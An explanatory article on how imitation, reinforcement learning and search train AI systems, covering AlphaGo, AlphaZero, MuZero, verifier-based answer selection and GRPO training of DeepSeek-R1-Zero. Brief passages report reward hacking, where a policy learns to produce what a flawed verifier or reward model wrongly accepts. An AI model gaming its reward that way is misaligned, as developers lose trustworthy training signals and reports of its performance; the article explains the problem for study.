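# Reinforcement Learning and Search as Routes to Intelligence, and the Problem of a Reliable Reward Signal

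## What imitation, reinforcement learning and search each do

Imitation trains a computer program to reproduce examples, usually ones that people made. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, the result receives a numerical score, and the training procedure changes the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Search gets better results from a program while it is in use by generating many candidate actions or answers, comparing them and choosing one. The leading language models draw on all three. Their developers first train a network to predict a very large body of text, which is imitation, then apply reinforcement learning, and may let the finished model write several answers to a hard question before it returns one.

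Imitation takes a program roughly to the level of the people who supplied the examples. Reinforcement learning and search can take it further, since a score can favour an action that appears rarely or never in the examples. But the score has to be right, and it has to stay right while a strong optimiser tries to raise it. It also has to be quick and easy to obtain, because these methods use it thousands or millions of times.

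### The terms, in a game of chess

A program learning chess chooses its moves by a rule called its policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that takes in the position and gives each possible move a probability. An attempt is one complete game. The reward signal is the number the program receives for what it did, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

The aim of training has a standard formal statement, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out as choosing the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards:

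$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the position at step $t$, $a_t$ is the move, $R$ is the reward, and the expectation averages over everything left to chance, including the opponent's replies. In chess, every term before the last move is zero.

The function $V_\pi$ is the value function, the reward still to come from a given position. With these rewards it is simply the chance of winning from there. A program has to estimate it from play, and one simple method moves the estimate for each position a small step towards the estimate for the position that followed:

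$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

If a position's estimated value is 0.50, the next position's is 0.70 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.52. Over many games, these updates carry the final results back to the estimates for early moves, so the program can make a usable judgement of move 12 without waiting for move 60.

In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton records the common complaint that reward, a single number, is too narrow to express goals such as raising a family or saving the planet. But he notes that machine learning is making reward the standard way to state goals.

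### What imitation aims at

Imitation needs no reward. In its basic form, called behaviour cloning, engineers collect games by good players and train the policy to give a high probability to the move the player made in each position. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines imitation learning as a problem in which the learner sees only demonstrations but is judged by a reward it never observed.

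A base model, meaning a language model before any reinforcement learning, is trained in the same way. The position is the text so far, and the move is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to maximise the sum of $\log \pi(a_h \mid x, a_1 \ldots a_{h-1})$ over the tokens $a_h$ of the training text, where $x$ is the context. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behaviour cloning, so results about imitators in games and robotics are relevant to language models too.

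The first limit of imitation is that it optimises agreement with the data, regardless of success. Suppose that in some chess position human players choose move A in 5% of games and move B in the other 95%, and that A wins 60% of the time and B only 40%. A perfect imitator plays A in 5% of its games and wins 41% overall (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4). Training on more of these games would only make its estimate of the 5% more precise.

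Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved more generally that a model exactly reproducing a mixture of experts earns the average of their rewards, so at least one of the experts does as well or better. They also found the main exception, by training networks on Lichess chess games by players below a set rating, with no information about ratings. Networks limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, roughly the strength of the chess engine Stockfish at level 1. They did so only at a very low temperature, which makes a network choose its most probable move nearly every time.

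This happened because the network was in effect taking a majority vote. If 40% of weak players find the right move and the other 60% scatter over a dozen different mistakes, the right move is the most common one, and a network that always plays it makes fewer mistakes than any of the players it learned from. A network can therefore play somewhat better than the players in its data, but their level still limits it. The network limited to players up to 1500 showed no such gain, and Zhang and colleagues found that the effect depends on diverse data. In the position with moves A and B, the majority vote does slightly worse, because it plays B every time and wins 40%.

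### How small errors compound

The second limit is that an imitator's mistakes compound over many steps. It learns from positions that good players reached, but its own mistakes lead to positions they seldom reach, where it has few examples to go on and errs more often. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the resulting loss. If the imitator's error rate per step is $\epsilon$, measured on the expert's own positions, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over $T$ steps the imitator's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

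The bound grows with the square of $T$ because one mistake can spoil every step after it. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and can spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a game of 40 moves, isolated mistakes would spoil 0.04 moves on average ($T\epsilon$), while the bound is 1.6 ($T^2\epsilon$). At 80 moves, the figures are 0.08 and 6.4.

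Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems reach the bound. In their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner plays, the expert gives the right action for each position the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged data. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss once the expert takes over, the excess loss falls to about $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to length. DAgger beat earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert to judge the learner's positions, and nobody can do that for a program meant to become better than every expert.

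The bound does not settle how badly errors compound in practice. Foster and colleagues proved that error need not grow with length when the network can represent the expert's policy, training uses the logarithmic loss that language models use, and the total reward has a fixed range. Their experimental results on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this. Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case in which the network cannot fully represent its data, which seems likely for a network of limited size and all the text on the internet. In that case the error does grow with length, and they proved that no objective built up token by token can avoid growth at least in proportion to length. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that compounding comes more from a poor fit between learner and expert than from a shortage of data.

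*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple imitators can grow exponentially with sequence length when actions are continuous, such as the forces a robot applies, whereas with discrete tokens it grows at most polynomially. For language models, then, $T^2\epsilon$ is best read as a worst case, and the harm should shrink as the network's fit to its data improves.

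### What a score adds

Suppose the chess program is now rewarded for winning and plays 1,000 games from the position with moves A and B. It plays A in about 50 games and wins 30, and plays B in about 950 and wins 380. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of moves that led to wins more often than average and lowers the rest, so the program plays A more often. After enough rounds it plays A nearly always and wins 60% of its games. More imitation would not have produced this improvement.

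This works only because the policy tried A. Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Most untried moves are worse, so exploring loses some games. It also takes repetition, because a win rate measured over 50 games is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Fifty games are enough to tell 60% from 40%, but not from 55%.

Search can find the same move without any training. Before choosing, the program plays out a few hundred games from A and a few hundred from B, compares the win rates and picks A. The policy doesn't change, so the program has to repeat the search next time. (Tree search, which explores branching lines of play, and self-play, in which a program plays against itself, are much stronger versions of these ideas.) Evolutionary search works on whole programs instead of moves. It keeps a population of policies, has each play some games,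 discards the weak ones and makes altered copies of the strong ones. The win rate is then a fitness signal, the same kind of number as a reward but used to select among candidates.

### Fifty attempts and one answer

The gain from selection depends on the model's success rate and the number of attempts. Suppose a language model solves a mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. In general, the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the success rate. Researchers call this coverage. Its average over a set of problems is also called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

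The person who asked the question needs one answer, however, and an answer drawn at random from the 50 is still right only 5% of the time. Reaching 92% requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded. This is the job of a verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model, and its mistakes matter a great deal. The table gives the chance that the final answer is correct when the system returns the first attempt the verifier accepts, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct one.

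| Attempts | Verifier accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 51% |
| 500 | over 99% | 84% | 51% |

The last column stops at 51% because, out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 950 are wrong, and the verifier accepts all 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general result that an imperfect verifier does almost as well as a perfect one with few attempts but reaches a ceiling with many. Running the same verifier twice helps less than one might hope, because a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again.

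Real problems also differ in difficulty, which the formula ignores when $p$ is an average. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from several models of the time. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. Most of the problems were therefore far harder for the model than the average implied. The Pythia models solved none of them in 10,000 attempts, so a verifier would have had no correct answer to select.

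Brown and colleagues then measured how well selecting from many attempts works. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with test suites to check each repair, a model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. But when the system had to choose a final answer, by majority vote or with a reward model (a network trained to score answers), the method that improved most over that range went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

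*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting stops improving with more attempts because it returns the model's most common answer. If the right answer appears in 5% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%, further attempts only make the vote more certain to pick the wrong one. According to *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), reliable selection needs another source of information, such as running the code or checking the proof. The paper adds that a check on finished answers does not necessarily help in choosing between half-finished ones. A value function is meant to help with that choice.

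Reinforcement learning depends even more on the verifier, because the policy is trained on the verifier's judgments. Of 50 attempts at the mathematics problem, two or three will be right on average. If the verifier also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, about two wrong attempts earn the same reward, so nearly half of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. In the worst case, the policy learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, which is called reward hacking.

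In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that methods built on human knowledge of a subject help at first and then stall, while general methods that use ever cheaper computation work better in the long run. He singled out search and learning as two such general methods, with chess and Go among his main examples.

In chess and Go, the rules determine who won, without error and with almost no effort. No such rule exists for an essay, a diagnosis or a research plan. The central problem for both reinforcement learning and search is finding a score for such work that is easy to obtain, frequent and still correct when a system optimises for it. People can judge the results of almost any task, but this is slow and expensive. Programs such as test suites and proof checkers are fast, but they work only where someone can write down what success means. A model can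 judge quickly on nearly any subject, but it makes its own errors. Simulations can generate many outcomes, but they are useful only as far as they resemble the real world. Real outcomes, such as whether a drug works in patients, are the hardest to dispute, but they can take years to arrive.

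## How search and self-play passed the best human players

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves, and the game has roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions, so no computer can examine every continuation. Chess programs handled the same problem by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this approach failed in Go, where the value of a group of stones depends on the whole board and nobody found a good enough formula.

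In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first trained by imitating human games. In 2017 DeepMind published two successors that started from random play and used no human games: AlphaGo Zero, for Go, and AlphaZero, for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both became far stronger than any human player.

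Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 had already learned by playing against itself. So had TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, which came close to the level of the former world champion Bill Robertie after 1.5 million games. AlphaGo Zero's main innovation was to use search during training, so that the network learned from better moves than it would have picked by itself.

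### The training loop

The network, written $f_\theta$, takes in a position $s$ and returns two things, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for each move. The number $v$ is the value, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (even) to +1 (certain win). The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, which start out random. Training then repeats four steps:

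1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs a tree search, which uses $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ to look ahead and returns improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
2. It draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. For each position in the game, training adjusts $\theta$ to bring $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ closer to $z$.
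4. The program plays its next games with the updated network, which makes its searches stronger.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same loop for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. As the network improves, it guides the search better, so the expert improves too. DAgger, the method from the previous section, needs an expert better than the learner. In expert iteration, the search can fill that role at any level, since it normally plays better than the network it relies on. But the search improves on the network only while the value estimates are accurate enough, a condition that *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) makes explicit.

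### How the search chooses where to look

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves already in the tree and stops at the first new position, which the network evaluates. The program then includes that value in the running average of every move along the path. Older versions of the method evaluated the new position by playing random moves to the end of the game.

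At each position on the way down, the program takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move $a$, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, or 0 if there have been none. $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability that the network assigned to the move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through $a$, and the sum adds these counts over all moves $b$ from the same position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls the amount of exploration. The second term is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior, shrinks as a move collects visits, and slowly grows while the search visits other moves.

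In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. The values in the fifth column are invented.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken and value found | New average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (highest prior breaks the tie), +0.2 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A, −0.6 | −0.20 |
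| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B, +0.3 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B, +0.1 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B, +0.3 | +0.23 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.22 | B, +0.1 | +0.20 |

For example, the score of A in the second row is $0.2 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1}/2 = 0.50$. That simulation follows A and then the opponent's reply, which the same rule chooses from the opponent's side. The reply is strong, so the value drops to −0.6 and the search moves on to B.

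After six simulations, the search has visited A twice, B four times and C never. Each move's search probability is its share of the visits, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is (0.33, 0.67, 0), whereas the network's $\mathbf{p}$ was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the averages of A and B did not change, C's growing bonus would lead the search to visit it on the twelfth simulation. Real searches are much longer, since AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move and AlphaZero used 800 in training.

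Because a move's score is an average, the search tolerates some error in the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, point out that errors tend to cancel when a program averages many evaluations. Traditional chess search scores a position by its single best line, which may look best only because of a large error.

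Self-play also needs variety, or the program would play nearly the same game over and over. In backgammon, the dice provide it. Go has no dice, so DeepMind's programs add random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position. In the opening, they also sample each move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ instead of always playing the most visited one.

### What the network learns from each position

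AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train on the same loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual result. The second, the cross-entropy, adds up $-\pi_a \log p_a$ over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third penalises large network weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

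Suppose the network in the example gave the position a value of 0.1 and the program went on to win. The first term is $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$. The second is $-(0.33 \log 0.6 + 0.67 \log 0.3)$, or about 0.97, compared with a minimum of 0.64. Training therefore raises the value, lowers the probability of A and raises that of B. When a similar position comes up, the search starts with B as the most probable move, and its simulations explore that line more deeply.

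Only the game result $z$, which the rules determine, comes from outside the program. The search probabilities depend on the network's values, and the network is trained to make those values predict $z$. A wrong evaluation can mislead the search for a while, but the program then loses games that the network predicted it would win, and training corrects the evaluation.

### Training scale and match results

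After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A longer run of 40 days and about 29 million games took AlphaGo Zero to a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

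AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random noise. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and tested each one in a 100-game match against a leading program.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
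| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60, none, 40 |

The training times are short because 5,000 TPUs played the games while another 64 trained the network. The chess match was a weaker test because Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and 1 GB of memory for storing positions, which chess programmers criticised as too little. Even so, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been very good at choosing which lines to examine.

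The method could be applied to different games, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### What search adds and what learning adds

One way to separate the network's strength from the contribution of search is to let a trained network play its most probable move without searching. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 with search, and puts the top human players at about 3,600 to 3,800, so AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only when it searched. Taken at face value, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

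KataGo, a later open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, shows in more detail how playing strength depends on search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts one KataGo network at about 2,738 Elo without search, the level of a weak professional. With 8 simulations per move it reaches about 3,063, and with 512 about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. Between 8 and 512 simulations, each doubling of the search adds an average of about 240 points.

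Experiments in Hex by Anthony and colleagues show that learning contributes just as much. Doubling a plain tree search from 10,000 to 20,000 simulations per move let it win only 56% of games against the original. When a trained network guided the search, it won 97%, although running the network doubled the time each simulation took. A network can also store much of what a search finds. One trained to imitate the plain search won 87 of 162 games against it without any lookahead.

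AlphaGo Zero's network shows the same effect at a higher level. Without search, it has an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which needed a large search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015. Training had enabled the network to play nearly as well with a single pass per move as the earlier program did with that search.

Self-play can also work without search during training. In the 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind improved a policy network by plain reinforcement learning on self-play games. *Learning to Play* reports that this network, choosing moves without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that searches. A network trained only on human moves won 11%. Liu and Wang went further with QZero, which learned Go from random play and never searched during training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached roughly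 the level of AlphaGo. However, no program described here reached AlphaZero's level without search in training, and QZero's modest hardware makes a direct comparison of efficiency impossible.

### Training with and without human games

The 2016 AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions and reached 57% accuracy. DeepMind later trained a version of AlphaGo Zero on human games for comparison. That version learned faster at first but ended up weaker than the one that learned from self-play, which shows the limit on imitation described in the previous section.

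That comparison was between pure imitation and self-play. AlphaGo Master is a better test of human games as a starting point, because DeepMind trained it on human games first and then improved it by self-play with largely the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Master beat the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. The result shows that a Go program could learn without human games and be no weaker for it. It doesn't prove that starting from human games permanently weakens a program, since Master also used input features that its designers had written by hand.

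AlphaGo Zero's progress suggests why self-play could surpass human play. After three hours of training it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 47 hours it favoured a corner sequence that professionals also play often, but it later dropped that sequence for a new variation. Training it to imitate professionals would have taught it their sequence sooner, but would have given it no reason to switch to the new one.

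### Move 37

The best-known example of a move outside human habit is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Go players had traditionally avoided such moves because they let the opponent take secure territory along the side, and some commentators at first suspected a mistake. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

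The 2016 program gave move 37 a prior probability of about one in ten thousand, which came from a network trained on human games. A program that only imitated those games would have played the move about once in ten thousand such positions. DeepMind also had a version of the network improved by self-play, but *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) notes that the human-trained version guided the search better.

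The selection rule shows how a search can still reach such a move. With a prior of 0.0001 and $c_{\text{puct}}$ at 1.25, the setting DeepMind used in later programs, the bonus of an unvisited move is only 0.005 after 1,600 simulations. After a million it is 0.125, enough for the search to try the move if the alternatives look no better than an even chance of winning. From then on, selection depends mainly on the move's average value, and in AlphaGo much of that value came from a second network, trained on self-play games. A low prior therefore delays a good move but doesn't rule it out, as long as the search is long enough and the move's value estimate is high.

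### MuZero learns the rules as a model

AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had the exact rules. Its search used them to determine which moves were legal, what position each one led to, and whether the game was over and who had won. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model made of three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second, which the search uses to look ahead, takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

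To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, starts from the first position and applies the second function once for each of the next five moves. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted move probabilities with those from the search, and the predicted value with how the game went. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed to make these predictions, so it doesn't have to look like a board.

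MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, the learned model also worked well in searches of 10 seconds per move, although it was trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. On 57 Atari video games, MuZero beat the previous best method in 42. More search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was less accurate for Atari.

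They also tested what search contributed to learning by training the same network on the Atari game Ms. Pacman without search. The network learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

MuZero could plan without the rules, but it still needed to train on millions of games played under them, with an exact result at the end of each one. The rules limited the program to legal moves and decided the winner.

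### The conditions that made the loop work

Go, chess and shogi share four properties that made this loop possible, and most real tasks lack at least two of them.

The rules are exact, so a program can see precisely where a move leads without playing it. Schrittwieser and colleagues give robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas where such planning does not directly apply, because nobody has a perfect simulator. A learned model can fill the gap, but the Atari results suggest that its errors limit how far ahead it is worth looking. (A later section covers learned models of the wider world.)

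AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second, and a lost game used only computing time. By contrast, a clinical trial takes years, and its failures harm people.

The result of a game is beyond dispute, and a program cannot raise its score by persuading anyone. Designers still have to choose what to reward. Liu and Wang added a bonus for the margin of victory because, they note, earlier Go programs stopped competing for every point once a game was practically decided. Choosing what to reward is much harder in most professional work, because competent people disagree about which of two essays or business plans is better.

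In self-play, the opponent is always close to the learner's own level. AlphaZero plays against its own latest network, so its win rate stays near one half throughout training. A beginner that played only against Stockfish would lose every game, and training cannot separate good moves from bad ones if every position is labeled "lost". A learner gets the most information per attempt when it succeeds about half the time, as a later section explains. Most tasks have no such opponent. Designing a bridge or preparing a tax return does not get harder as the learner improves, so somebody has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty.

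Self-play also tests a program only against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained solely to defeat KataGo. It won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, though it generally played Go poorly. Millions of self-play games had not exposed the weakness, because neither side had learned to exploit it.

Mathematics with a proof checker is the useful task most like Go. The rules of inference are exact, checking is fast, and a proof that passes is correct. But mathematics has no opponent, and the checker does not supply the next theorem at the right level of difficulty.

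## How reinforcement learning is applied to language models

Developers give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, because the model has no opponent to play against. The model is the policy, and each complete answer is one attempt. The reward usually comes only at the end, and is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two typical checks. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer, which the model has to put in a marked box, with the known one. For a programming task, a program runs the model's code on inputs with known correct outputs. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

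### One training step

1. The training program picks a problem, or in practice a batch of them.
2. The current model writes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A checking program scores every attempt.
4. The training program compares each score with the others in its group. It then adjusts the network so that the tokens of the better attempts become more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
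5. The updated model writes the attempts for the next step.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) found that generating responses (step 2) took most of the time, because a model writes one token at a time.

The attempts have to come from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training on correct answers from the original model with training on correct answers from the model as it improved. The two methods did about equally well at first, but the second later did clearly better.

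### The policy gradient

Step 4 uses a formula called the policy gradient, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, set out in general form. With a single reward $R$ at the end of the attempt, it becomes:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the average reward that the model earns with its current parameters $\theta$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change to the parameters that would make token $a_t$ more probable after the text $s_t$. The formula multiplies that change by the advantage $R - b$, where $R$ is the reward for the attempt and the baseline $b$ is roughly the reward to expect on this problem. All the tokens in an attempt become more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is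 below.

The formula uses only the value of the reward, so the checker can be any program that returns a number. Subtracting the baseline can make the update much less noisy without changing its average direction.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes the baseline from a value function, a second network about as large as the model. This network is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that long reasoning makes it even harder to train, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote.

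### GRPO and a worked example

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the second network. The baseline is the average score of the group, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of correct attempts.

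| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success or a rare failure gets a large weight. If all 8 attempts are right or all 8 are wrong, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Such groups are common on hard problems. If the model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, about 66% of groups of 8 contain no correct attempt. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of its attempts, over 99% contain none.

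Verma describes a run on a task the model could not do at all, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps. In another run, on hard competition mathematics, 70% of steps had zero reward. Verma nearly stopped that run, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

The full objective also limits how far one step can move the model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

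Here $|o_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model generated it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. The last term, with strength $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

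### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known public demonstration of this method, and the work later appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate example answers. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

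The training problems came from mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for separating the reasoning from the answer. They used no reward models for these tasks because they had found that a policy learns to exploit such models during large-scale training.

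Each training step used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. This took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding the base model.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The next table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model by conventional training.

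| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
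| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero improved most on tasks like those its reward could check. On IFEval it scored below the base model's 58.6%. It also mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which the reward did not penalize. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain on software repairs to slow tests, which limited how much reinforcement learning they could apply there.

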